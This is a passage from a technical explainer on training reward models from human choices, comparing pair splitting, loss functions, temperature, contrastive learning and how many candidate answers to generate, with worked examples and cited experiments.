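Correlated pairs also caused a problem when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training examples that didn't help it judge new ones.

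The researchers attributed the overfitting to repetition. Each response appears in K − 1 pairs, so in a shuffled dataset it can contribute to K − 1 separate updates of the model. This reward model tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once, and a single pass through the shuffled pairs already included each response up to eight times.

They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in a single update. The model then had to process each response only once, since the same score could be used in every comparison. This saved a lot of computation, and accuracy on held-out data improved considerably. Lambert describes this grouping as the usual practice when a prompt has several comparisons.

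Shuffling doesn't change the total loss or the scores that minimise it, so a consistent split doesn't prevent this failure. The consistency argument relied on options that win some comparisons and lose others. In a dataset for language models, most responses appear under only one prompt. If only one person chose from A, B, C and D, and picked B, then B never lost, and the loss would keep falling as B's score rose. The main limit on B's score is that the same parameters also have to score the responses to thousands of other prompts. But a large network can memorise individual responses, and each repetition makes that easier.

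OpenAI's data were rankings, in which every response appears in the same number of pairs. Picking one response from nine instead gives eight pairs, all with the same chosen response and each with a different rejected one. Shuffling these pairs would probably cause overfitting too, mainly by helping the model memorise winners, but the InstructGPT experiment didn't test this.

### Choice sets of different sizes

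If every pair has the same weight, a pick from nine options counts eight times as much as a pick from two, although each is a single decision. Khetan and Oh derived better weights from a bound on the estimation error. When someone picks one of K options, their method gives each pair a weight of 1/(K − 1), so the weights from one choice add up to 1. This is the same as averaging the loss over the pairs in each choice instead of summing it.

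One simulation compared equal weights with the recommended weights, using two groups of people. The first group of 1,024 ranked their top eight out of 128 items, and the second group of 81,920 each picked a single favourite from a set whose size varied between experiments. When those sets held two items, equal weights gave a squared error roughly ten times as large as the recommended weights did. A top-eight ranking amounts to eight successive picks, so the first group made about 9 percent of all the picks. But each of its rankings splits into 988 pairs, so it supplied over 92 percent of the pairs, and with equal weights the second group's choices had little influence.

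The weights matter much less when most choice sets have the same size. In the Discord data that Wu and colleagues collected, 94 percent of the sets had four images. The 530 sets of two make up 2.1 percent of the choices and would supply 0.7 percent of the pairs, so reweighting them could hardly change the result. When the options are nearly equal, weights proportional to 1/K do slightly better than 1/(K − 1).

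OpenAI's researchers also averaged over pairs, dividing the loss for each InstructGPT prompt by its number of pairs. For a single pick, this is the same rule as Khetan and Oh's, but the two differ for full rankings. Khetan and Oh give each star a total weight of 1, so a ranking of nine responses, which contains eight stars, counts for 8, and a ranking of four counts for 3. OpenAI's rule counts both as 1. This wastes information if the Plackett-Luce model is right. But the eight stars come from one labeler judging one prompt, and a reward model has to work on prompts it wasn't trained on, so there is a case for giving every prompt equal weight. Ragain and Ugander also found the Plackett-Luce model least reliable for the lower places in a ranking.

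## Choosing the loss

A developer can split each choice into pairs or keep the choice set whole when computing the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Both methods reach the true scores if the Luce rule holds and there is enough data. But they move the scores by different amounts after each pick, so they can learn at different rates from limited data.

### Four formulas

Let w be the winner's score and rⱼ the score of loser j, and let every sum run over the K − 1 losers. The softmax loss is minus the log of the probability that the Luce rule gives to the winner:

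softmax loss = −log(exp(w) / (exp(w) + Σⱼ exp(rⱼ))) = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(rⱼ − w))

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(w) gives the second form. The pairwise logistic loss takes one loser at a time and adds up the results:

summed pairwise loss = Σⱼ log(1 + exp(rⱼ − w))

Dividing this by K − 1 gives the averaged pairwise loss. A margin loss, or hinge loss, replaces the logarithm with a straight line that stops at zero:

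hinge loss = Σⱼ max(0, m − (w − rⱼ))

The developer sets the margin m in advance. Once the winner leads a loser by m, that loser adds nothing to the loss.

Suppose the model has the true scores for A, B, C and D (strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1) and the person picks B. The softmax loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20. The summed pairwise loss is 1.65, the averaged one is 0.55, and the hinge loss with a margin of 1 is 1.88. These formulas measure different things, so a lower loss doesn't mean a better method. With only two options (K = 2), the softmax and pairwise losses are identical.

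Ziegler and colleagues used the softmax loss for their one-of-four picks. (The formula in their paper lacks its minus sign, so minimising it would make the picked option less likely.) Today the pairwise logistic loss is more common, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default for training reward models on pairs. OpenAI used the averaged version for InstructGPT.

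Some developers add a margin inside the logistic loss, so that the winner's score has to lead by more when the preference was stronger. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) mentions a reward model trained this way on pairs built from GPT-4's numerical ratings. A single pick can't supply such margins because it doesn't show how strong the preference was.

### What one pick does to the scores

Training moves each score in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to that score. The list of these slopes is the gradient.

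The softmax loss is −w + log W, where w is the winner's score and W is the sum of the exponentials of all the options' scores, including the winner's. The slope of log W with respect to any option's score is the exponential of that score divided by W, which is the option's Luce probability. A gradient step therefore lowers each loser's score in proportion to the probability the model gave it, and raises the winner's score in proportion to one minus the winner's probability.

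For a single pair, the slope of log(1 + exp(r − w)) with respect to r is exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(w)). This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the loser would beat the winner if they were the only two options. The loser's score goes down by this amount, and the winner's score goes up by the sum of these amounts over all losers.

The table shows the moves when the person picks B, for a step size of 1. Real steps are much smaller, but the proportions are the same.

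| Option | Softmax | Summed pairwise | Averaged pairwise | Hinge, margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.400 | −0.571 | −0.190 | −1 |
| B (picked) | +0.700 | +1.221 | +0.407 | +2 |
| C | −0.200 | −0.400 | −0.133 | −1 |
| D | −0.100 | −0.250 | −0.083 | 0 |

The softmax loss concentrates on the strongest loser. It moves A four times as far as D, in proportion to their strengths, while the pairwise loss moves A only 2.3 times as far. The pairwise loss compares each loser with B alone, so A doesn't affect how far C and D move. Under the softmax loss, a strong loser takes probability from the others, so they move less.

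The choice of loss matters most when a pick is surprising and the choice set is large. Suppose somebody picks an option of strength 1 over eight options, each of strength 9. The softmax loss raises the winner by 0.99 and lowers each loser by 0.12. The summed pairwise loss raises the winner by 7.2 and lowers each loser by 0.9. One careless click can therefore have a large effect under the summed loss, although averaging the pairs reduces the winner's increase to 0.9.

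Both losses still leave the true scores unchanged on average. Under the softmax loss, A's score rises by 0.6 in the 40 percent of cases where people pick A and falls by 0.4 in the other 60 percent, so the changes cancel. Under the pairwise loss, the changes have different sizes but also cancel.

A neural network computes every option's score from the same parameters, so training can't adjust each score independently. Training backpropagates the changes in the table to these shared parameters, and if answers A and B are similar enough, training on a choice of B can even raise A's score.

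### At equal scores the losses agree

If all the scores are equal, the softmax loss lowers each loser's score by 1/K and raises the winner's by (K − 1)/K. The summed pairwise loss lowers each loser's score by 1/2 and raises the winner's by (K − 1)/2. Each pairwise change is K/2 times the softmax change, so the two gradients point in the same direction. With sets of four, the pairwise changes are twice as large, and halving the step size for the pairwise loss makes the two updates identical.

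A new reward model starts close to this state. Ziegler and colleagues began with a random final layer, so the first scores carried no information about which answers people preferred. They also trained with Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size and so largely removes a constant factor like K/2. If all the choice sets have the same size, the choice between the two losses therefore hardly matters early in training, before the scores spread out.

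When choice sets vary in size, the factor K/2 varies too. Multiplying the summed pairwise loss by 2/K gives the same gradient as the softmax loss when all scores are equal. This explains why weights proportional to 1/K do slightly better than 1/(K − 1) when the options are nearly equal. The softmax loss needs no such weights because it already counts each choice as one observation.

If the developer keeps each choice set together, both losses need only one score per option, so the amount of computation is no reason to prefer either.

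### Why the hinge loss loses the gaps

The hinge loss moves every loser inside the margin by the same amount, however close or distant it is. This makes it a poor way to recover scores from noisy choices. Consider only A and B, where A wins 4/7 of the time. With a margin of 1, the average hinge loss is lowest when A's score is exactly 1 above B's. The answer would be the same if A won 51 percent or 90 percent of the time. (It does change for extreme shares in larger sets, because the pairs then pull against each other.)

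With all four options, the 1,000 picks from the earlier example don't even determine the order. One solution gives A and B the same score, and C and D a score 1 lower. Another scores B and C 1 below A, and D 1 below them. Both solutions have the same total loss, which is lower than that of the true scores. More picks in the same proportions won't resolve this.

One advantage of the hinge loss is that it stops pushing the scores apart once the winner leads every loser by the margin, whereas a logistic loss never quite stops.

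### How much data the softmax loss saves

A consistent method can still use data inefficiently. Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of fitting full rankings of K answers. The joint method minimises the negative log of the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking. The split method breaks the ranking into all its pairs and uses the pairwise logistic loss, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. They proved that both methods' estimates approach the true parameters, and that the joint method's estimates have lower variance when there is a lot of data.

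In general, if the model of choice is right, maximising the probability of the data gives the lowest variance a well-behaved estimator can reach in the limit of infinite data. The split method maximises something else, because it treats overlapping pairs as if they were independent. The proof assumes scores are weighted sums of fixed features, so it covers training the last layer of a reward model but not the whole network.

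Zhu and colleagues also ran a simulation with three randomly drawn features and between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine options. Both methods' errors shrank as the number of rankings grew. The joint method had the smaller error, and the difference was larger with nine options than with four.

If the options are about equally strong, one can calculate the size of the lead from the two gradients. The split method has about 6 percent more variance for rankings of four and 14 percent more for rankings of nine, so a developer could make up the difference by collecting 6 or 14 percent more rankings.

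The result carries over to single choices only in part. Zhu and colleagues assume complete rankings, and point to earlier work by Shah and colleagues (2015) for the case where people select only the best option. The general argument still applies, because the softmax loss is minus the log of the probability of the pick. But the advantage is smaller and can vanish altogether:

- If the options are nearly equal, the two gradients are proportional, so both losses use the picks equally well.
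- If everybody sees the same choice set and each option has its own free score, the two losses give identical estimates. Setting each option's score to the log of its number of picks fits the four-way split exactly, and it also fits every pair exactly.

The pairwise and softmax losses give estimates with different variances when options share parameters and their scores are spread out. Suppose a developer knows the scores of A, B, C and D up to a common multiplier, and uses picks from all four to estimate that multiplier. The estimate from the pairwise loss then has 3 percent more variance than the estimate from the softmax loss, or 9 percent more if the true scores are twice as far apart.

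These savings are modest and depend on the Luce rule being right. The softmax loss is still the better default when the data contains whole choice sets, since it requires nothing extra and gives correct error bars under the model. But someone whose software accepts only pairs won't lose much by averaging the pairwise loss over each choice.

### When nobody ever picks the other option

Suppose everyone who sees A and B picks A. Both the softmax and pairwise losses are then log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is A's lead over B. The loss keeps falling as g grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. It does so more and more slowly, because the slope shrinks to 0.0067 at a lead of 5 and 0.000045 at a lead of 10. With freely adjustable scores and ordinary gradient descent, ten times as much training adds about 2.3 to the lead, and the size of the lead depends mainly on how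 long training lasted.

Noise-free data can come from a program that stands in for a person. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human with a model trained on Amazon reviews, which always picked the continuation it rated most positive. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these picks, they trained the policy nearly as well as with direct access to the ratings. Noise-free choices can therefore teach a model which options are better, even though they don't show how much better.

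Human data can also look noise-free when each prompt gets only one pick. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model on each pick only once to avoid overfitting. They also rescaled the model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the original language model. The scale matters when training a policy on the scores, because the training objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model. Doubling the scores without changing the penalty would halve the penalty's relative weight.

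Zhu and colleagues handle the problem in theory by limiting the size of the parameters. Their error bounds grow exponentially with that limit, because once the better of two options nearly always wins, each pick gives little information about the gap between their scores. If A wins 50 times out of 50, a gap of 6 fits the data about as well as a gap of 12.

Near-certain preferences also make predictions for other pairs unstable. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example with three options. In the data, the first beats the second 99 percent of the time, and the second beats the third 2 percent of the time. Suppose one model learns 99.99 percent for the first comparison and another learns 98.01 percent, while both get the second comparison right. The models look almost the same. Yet the first gives the first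 option a 99.5 percent chance of beating the third, and the second gives it a 50 percent chance. (The paper prints 96 percent for the first model, but its own formula gives 99.5.)

The percentages are nearly equal, but the scores differ greatly. A 98.01 percent chance corresponds to a lead of 3.9, and a 99.99 percent chance to a lead of 9.2. The third option leads the second by 3.9, so the first model puts the first option far ahead of the third, while the second model puts them level.

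According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Xu and Kankanhalli proved that the Plackett-Luce model is less sensitive in this way than the Bradley-Terry model. But their result is about the probabilities of whole rankings. Changing the loss doesn't make a prediction about two options less sensitive, because the same scores give the same pairwise probability whichever loss produced them. Comparing the first and third options directly would help much more.

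### Temperature

Many versions of the Luce rule divide each score by a positive number τ, called the temperature, before taking the exponential. In the random utility model, τ is the scale of the Gumbel noise. A higher temperature makes the predicted choices more random. As τ approaches zero, the highest-scoring option is always chosen, and a full ranking always lists the options in order of score, as *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026) notes.

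If the model can produce any score, the temperature τ adds nothing to what the model can represent. Doubling both τ and all the scores leaves every probability unchanged, so choices alone can't determine τ and the scale of the scores separately. Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 1.

When scores have a limited range, the temperature determines how close to 1 the chosen option's probability can get. Some models score an option by its cosine similarity to the prompt, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction and lies between −1 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a chosen option that scores 1 against three rejected options that each score −1 gets a probability of only 0.71. At a temperature of 0.1, its probability can be almost 1.

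Lowering the temperature also concentrates the downward move on the strongest loser. When somebody picks B and the temperature is 1, the softmax loss puts 57 percent of the total downward move on A, 29 percent on C and 14 percent on D. At a temperature of 0.5, with the same scores, A gets 76 percent and D gets 5. Near zero, the loss pushes down only the strongest loser, and only if it scores at least as high as the winner. A lower temperature can help when the scores are accurate and the top options are hard to tell apart, but it also makes training more sensitive to careless picks.

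### The same formula in contrastive learning

The softmax loss also appears in contrastive learning, which trains a model to recognise which things go together. There, the winner usually comes from the data rather than from a person's choice. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) used this loss, which they named InfoNCE, to train a model on recorded speech. Given the recording so far, the model had to pick the real continuation (the positive) from a set that also contained randomly drawn pieces of speech (the negatives).

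*Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) writes InfoNCE as log(1 + Σⱼ exp((rⱼ − w)/τ)), which is the softmax loss with similarities as the scores and a temperature τ. In *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026) treat the positive as the winner of a choice and the negatives as the losers, so minimising InfoNCE is the same as fitting the Luce rule with Gumbel noise of scale τ.

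InfoNCE and the loss for human choices have the same formula, but their scores can mean different things. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the best possible InfoNCE score is, apart from a constant, the log of how common an item is in this context divided by how common it is among the negatives. When the data are a person's choices from displayed sets, the best score is instead the log of the option's strength, and it doesn't depend on how often each option was displayed.

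How the losers are drawn can erase a preference. Suppose a developer knows that A, B, C and D received 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the picks for a prompt, but has lost the choice sets, so they invent losers by drawing at random from those same picks. Each option is then as common among the losers as among the winners, so InfoNCE gives all four the same score. Drawing the losers evenly from the four options would recover the right strengths.

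Training can also correct for how the losers were drawn by subtracting the log of each option's sampling probability from its score. *(Debiased) Contrastive Learning Loss for Recommendation (Technical Report)* (2023) points out that sampled softmax, an older method, includes this correction and InfoNCE doesn't. Under the Luce rule, a choice set that a person actually saw needs no correction if the person considered every option in it. Real losers also provide evidence that random ones don't, because the person could have picked them and didn't, whereas a random negative may be something the person would have loved.

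The choice of negatives also affects what a contrastive model learns. Van den Oord and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from their model's output. Accuracy was 64.6 percent when the negatives came from many speakers, including the current recording, but fell to 57.3 percent when they left out negatives from the current recording. Negatives from other speakers were probably too easy to reject, since the model could often do so by voice alone. Rejected answers in a preference dataset can also be too easy, if one answer is good and the rest are gibberish.

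Erol and colleagues argue that the Gumbel assumption often fits contrastive learning badly, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1 and Gumbel noise has no upper limit. A distribution with an upper limit was a much better fit for the highest similarities they found between non-matching images. Changing the loss to allow for this improved results on five vision benchmarks. Their fix matters little for reward models whose scores have no upper limit, but it shows that changing the noise assumption can make a measurable difference.

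### What happens in experiments

Theory favours the softmax loss for picks and the joint loss for rankings, but recent experiments haven't found a clear practical advantage. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, studied systems that choose which options to show while they learn. They noted that earlier guarantees, including those of Zhu and colleagues, didn't improve as rankings got longer and sometimes got worse. Zhu and colleagues had suspected that their analysis of the joint method was too loose. Lee and colleagues proved a guarantee that improves with the number of options. But according to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, they also found that splitting the rankings into pairs could be faster and work better in practice than using the joint loss on the same data.

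*Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, from August 2026, offers a direct test. Its researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, ranked sets of three, four or five pictures by how close the robot was to finishing the task. The researchers trained reward models on these rankings with either the joint loss or the pairwise loss on all the implied pairs. They repeated each run with five random seeds and measured how often the robot succeeded:

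| Task | Images ranked together | Joint loss | Split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| Open drawer | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| Open drawer | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Close door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| Close door | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| Close door | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Press button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| Press button | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| Press button | 5 | 26% | 7% |

The pairwise loss did better than the joint loss in six of the nine comparisons and averaged slightly higher, at 54 percent against 52. The paper emphasises the last row, where the joint loss did better by 19 points with a p-value of 0.045. But one such result in nine comparisons can easily arise by chance, and the p-value rose to 0.405 after the researchers corrected for this.

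The experiment doesn't show that the losses are equally good either, because success rates varied so much between seeds. On the door-closing task with rankings of five, the split method's five runs had success rates of 10, 25, 100, 100 and 0 percent. An experiment this noisy couldn't detect a difference of a few percent in the variance of the scores. The data also consisted of full rankings by an AI model, so the study is weak evidence about single picks by people.

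Pairwise losses have a mixed record against other kinds of loss too. *Pointwise or Pairwise* reviews cases where each option has a numerical rating that a model could learn to predict directly. Training on pairs gave better results for mathematical reasoning and for ordering speech recordings by quality, but neither approach was consistently better on Atari games.

Asking people for more information seems to help more reliably than changing the loss. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared picks with full rankings on two simulated control tasks, using 25 questions each. Rankings did significantly better, and ranking three options was as good as picking one from five. A theoretical bound in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) suggests that a ranking of the top m options may provide information up to m times as fast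 as the winner alone. However, the bound counts questions rather than answering time, and ranking takes a person longer than picking.

The choice of options can matter even more. In a small follow-up to the drawer experiment, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* kept the joint loss and asked for only one ranking of three images per training round. Across three seeds, the robot succeeded 27 percent of the time when the images were drawn at random and 93 percent when they were chosen to show different stages of the task.

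## Deciding how many options to show and where they come from

Developers who collect choices about text usually have a language model write the options. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, a model wrote four answers to each prompt, a second model scored them, and the developers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. *BEACON* (2025) compared a fixed 16 answers per prompt with an algorithm that starts with three and determines how many more to generate, up to 16. Such papers call the number of candidates N, which equals K when the chooser sees all of them.

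The best of 16 answers is usually better than the best of two, which suggests that more candidates give better data. But adding candidates also changes which answers are paired, and a preference model learns from those comparisons.

### What a model learns from the best of N

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes a setting in which every answer has a hidden true reward. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the chooser always picks the one with the highest reward. The developer pairs this winner with one loser, either a random one or the worst, and fits the Bradley-Terry model to the pairs.

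The mathematics is simpler if the loser doesn't come from the choice set, and the developer instead draws it separately from the same language model. Apart from a constant for each prompt, an answer's fitted score is then

score = log(its share of the winners / its share of the losers)

which has the same form as the InfoNCE score in the previous section. To find an answer's share of the winners, let F be the probability that a random candidate is no better than this answer, and G the probability that it is strictly worse. All N candidates are no better with probability Fᴺ, and all are strictly worse with probability Gᴺ. The answer is therefore the best of N with probability Fᴺ − Gᴺ.

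Suppose the language model writes A, B, C and D equally often, and the chooser always ranks them in that order. With N = 2, D wins only if both candidates are D, which has probability 1/16. C wins with probability 3/16, B with 5/16 and A with 7/16. Each answer makes up a quarter of the losers, so the fitted strengths are 7, 5, 3 and 1. With N = 4, the strengths are 175, 65, 15 and 1. The table leaves out pairs of identical answers.

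| N | Score gap between A and D | A beats B | C beats D | Pairs per 1,000 that compare C with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 58% | 75% | 83 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 73% | 94% | 21 |
| 8 | 11.0 | 90% | 99.6% | 1 |

The order is right at every N, and Pukdee and colleagues proved that this holds in general. But the sizes of the gaps depend only on N and on how often the model writes each answer, so they would be the same whether A were barely better than B or far better.

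The gap between two answers (the margin) grows roughly in proportion to N. It equals N times the log of the ratio of their F values, plus a remainder that stays bounded. For A and B, the margin is about 0.29 × N. A wider margin makes the order easier to learn because it takes a larger error in the fitted scores to reverse it.

The last column of the table shows the drawback of a larger N. As N grows, the best answer wins nearly every time, so the pairs compare it with everything else and hardly ever compare two middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues measure this effect with a quantity called connectivity. Two scoring functions may disagree about the gap in score between the answers in a pair. Connectivity is their average squared disagreement on the training pairs divided by that on the test pairs, for whichever two functions make this ratio lowest. If connectivity is low, two models can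 look alike on the training data and still rank the test answers differently.

In this example, A's near-certain wins are a bigger problem than falling connectivity. However large N gets, C and D are still compared with A often, and connectivity never drops below half its value for evenly spread pairs. But at N = 8, A beats C 99.6 percent of the time and D more than 99.99 percent, and such lopsided results provide little information about how C compares with D. The paper's error bound includes this effect in a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores, but treats that factor as a constant even though the range grows with N.

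### Why a perfect chooser breaks the Bradley-Terry model

In practice, the loser comes from the same choice set as the winner. A chooser who prefers A to C and makes no errors never picks C when A is available, so A wins in every record that contains both. The same is true of every other pair, so no finite gap between two options' scores fits the data.

Drawing the loser separately avoids this only because it produces some wrong records. If both candidates are D and the separately drawn loser is A, the data will wrongly record D as beating A. At N = 2, one in eight comparisons of A and D is wrong in this way, so their fitted strengths are in the ratio 7:1.

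This doesn't contradict the earlier result that pair-splitting is consistent under the Luce rule. The winner and losers share a choice set there too, but the chooser sometimes picks C over A, with the odds the Bradley-Terry model predicts. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proved that pairs always fit the Bradley-Terry model if the winner and loser are independent draws. The Luce rule shows that this independence isn't necessary. Sharing a choice set doesn't break the model by itself; the model fails here because the chooser always picks the best option.

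A model can still learn the order from these pairs. Pukdee and colleagues proved that if the developer caps the scores, the fitted score gaps approach those from separately drawn losers as N grows. The mean squared difference between the two sets of gaps shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) with a random loser, and exponentially with the worst loser. But without the cap, the gaps would grow with N, so for large N the cap determines much of the result in both cases.

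A fixed reward model that scores the candidates is close to this perfect chooser, at least by its own standard, but people are not, as the agreement rates of OpenAI's labelers showed. This matters for choosing N, because larger sets help much less when the chooser follows the Luce rule. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* shows that when the chooser names only the winner of each set, finding a nearly best option in a fixed pool takes as many picks with sets of any size as with pairs, up to constant factors. A larger set tests more options at once, but each has less chance of winning.

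The constant factors are small too. If the options are about equally strong and the sets are random, a pick from 16 options is worth only 1.9 picks from two, and a pick from a set of any size is always worth less than 2.

### What the experiments found

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the trade-off on artificial data with 16 items. A small neural network computed the hidden reward, and the losers were drawn separately. The test compared all items equally often. With few training pairs, larger N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

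A more realistic test used prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the answers, and an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, served as the perfect chooser. This time the rejected answers came from the same sets as the chosen ones. Larger N again helped when there were few choices. Accuracy was the same with 2,048 choices at N = 16 as with 8,192 choices at N = 2, but the N = 2 setup required generating only 16,384 answers instead of 32,768.

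On this data, N = 2 eventually matched the larger sets but never beat them. The researchers suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test pairs weren't spread evenly over all possible answers. So the evidence that a large N can reduce accuracy comes only from the artificial data. The real-text experiment shows that a large N can waste computation.

Pairing the winner with the worst loser worked better than pairing it with a random one when data was scarce, and about equally well when data was plentiful. This pairing distorts some of the score gaps under the Luce rule, but a perfect chooser's pairs don't determine finite gaps anyway. *DCRM* (2025) describes a method that searches all possible pairs of a prompt's candidates for the one that scores best on a measure of pair quality, instead of automatically taking the best and worst candidates.

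Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are easy to get. Their argument for large sets understates how many comparisons it takes to find the best candidate. They write that a simple tournament needs at most log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. Each comparison eliminates one candidate, so finding the best of N takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 instead of 4 when N is 16. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a procedure that takes N − 1 comparisons, keeping the best answer so far and comparing it with each remaining one in turn.

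For UltraFeedback, if a chooser can only compare two answers at a time, making 2,048 choices from sets of 16 takes 30,720 comparisons, while making 8,192 choices from pairs takes 8,192. The sets of 16 then require more generation and more labelling. They save labelling time only if the chooser can look over all 16 answers and pick one in less than four times the time it takes to choose between two.

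### Generating candidates that fall in between

Developers can also change which answers the language model tends to write. The margin between two answers grows faster with N if the model often writes answers of intermediate quality. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend generating more candidates that fall between the answers the preference model will have to tell apart. (The same share of in-between answers widens the margin more near the bottom of the ranking, because the formula depends on the ratio of the F values. In the example above, C and D are further apart than A and B at every N.)

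The experiment tested this by making candidates from a chosen 30-percentile band of reward scores either more or less common. It used sets of four candidates, with the rejected one picked at random, and only 512 training pairs per dataset. The results are averages over ten runs.

The safety experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF, whose answers are labelled for harmlessness. Adding low-scoring candidates, from the band centred on the 15th percentile, gave the clearest improvement, while adding candidates from around the 85th percentile substantially reduced accuracy. This fits the recommendation, since a preference model that must separate harmful answers from acceptable ones gains little from comparing two excellent answers.

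The mathematics experiments used the school-level problems in GSM8K. Accuracy rose when candidates from the middle of the range became rarer, and fell when the highest-scoring ones became more common. The first result seems to contradict the advice because the language model was already good at these problems. Its typical answer scored about 25, the same as the average correct answer in the test, while the wrong answers averaged about 15. Candidates in the middle of the model's own range therefore scored as well as the correct answers, and few scored between the wrong answers and the correct ones.

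This explanation is plausible, but it depends on where the scores happened to lie, and one could probably have explained a different result too. Accuracy also fell on UltraFeedback when mid-to-high-scoring candidates became more common. At least in these experiments, the useful change was to stop filling the choice sets with nearly equal good answers.

### When all the candidates share the same values

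Reshaping the candidates this way assumes that one hidden reward ranks them and that the model writes the answers that matter at least sometimes. Zhang and colleagues, who built Meta's Community Alignment dataset, give an example where the second assumption fails. Some people who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, collecting more choices won't reveal this difference.

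To find out how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses for each. One was an ordinary response from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension. Most prompts used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, or survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

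People within each country varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the corner for secular-rational and self-expression values, which included only 41 percent of the people surveyed.

The main analysis behind that figure excludes every choice in which the person picked the ordinary Llama response. People picked that response 61 percent of the time in the United States and 35 percent in India, the lowest share among the countries studied. Random picking would give 25 percent, so many people evidently liked the ordinary response. When the researchers included these choices, preferences shifted towards self-expression but still varied substantially within every country.

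Sampling more answers in the usual way doesn't solve the problem. Averaged across models, only 15 percent of sets of four ordinary samples contained a response with traditional values, and 30 percent contained one with survival values. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably produce more varied values.

The remedy was to have one model write all four responses together and to tell it to make them "represent diverse values". Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction named no particular values, but the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60 percent, and the share with a survival response rose to 53 percent.

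They then tested whether models learned more from the more varied sets. GPT-4o simulated a person with fixed values and picked the response that best matched them. They used these picks to adapt two Llama models in four ways, and GPT-4o compared the adapted models' answers with the originals'. The table shows how often the smaller Llama model beat its original after being adapted with a method that trains directly on pairs. A model that had learned nothing would win about 50 percent of the time.

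| Values behind the picks | Ordinary samples from one model | Ordinary samples from 21 models | Varied samples from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

One model with the new instruction did better than 21 models without it. Across all methods, values and model sizes, varied samples gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception used examples in the prompt to convey survival values to the smaller model. The experiment shows that a consistent preference can be almost impossible to learn from one source of options and easy to learn from another. It doesn't show that people would like the adapted models better, because GPT-4o both made the picks and judged the results.

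Community Alignment applies the method to human choices. It contains 233,319 picks by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66 percent of the picks concern text in languages other than English. Splitting all the picks into pairs would give about 700,000 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers study their disagreements directly. In the first turn of each conversation, one of the four responses is ordinary. This is a sensible precaution because a preference model will mostly have to score ordinary answers, and a training set of only deliberately varied answers would contain few examples of them.

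### How many options people can compare

Zhang and colleagues note that preference datasets typically offer at most four candidates. For long texts, reading time alone is a good reason to stop there. In the UltraFeedback result, 2,048 choices from 16 answers replaced 8,192 choices from two. A person choosing from the larger sets would read twice as many answers but only a quarter as many prompts, which saves reading only if a prompt is more than about 2.7 times as long as an answer. Ziegler and colleagues' Reddit task, with its long posts and short summaries, meets this condition, but a short question with a long answer doesn't. Real people would probably also gain less from the larger sets than the perfect chooser did.

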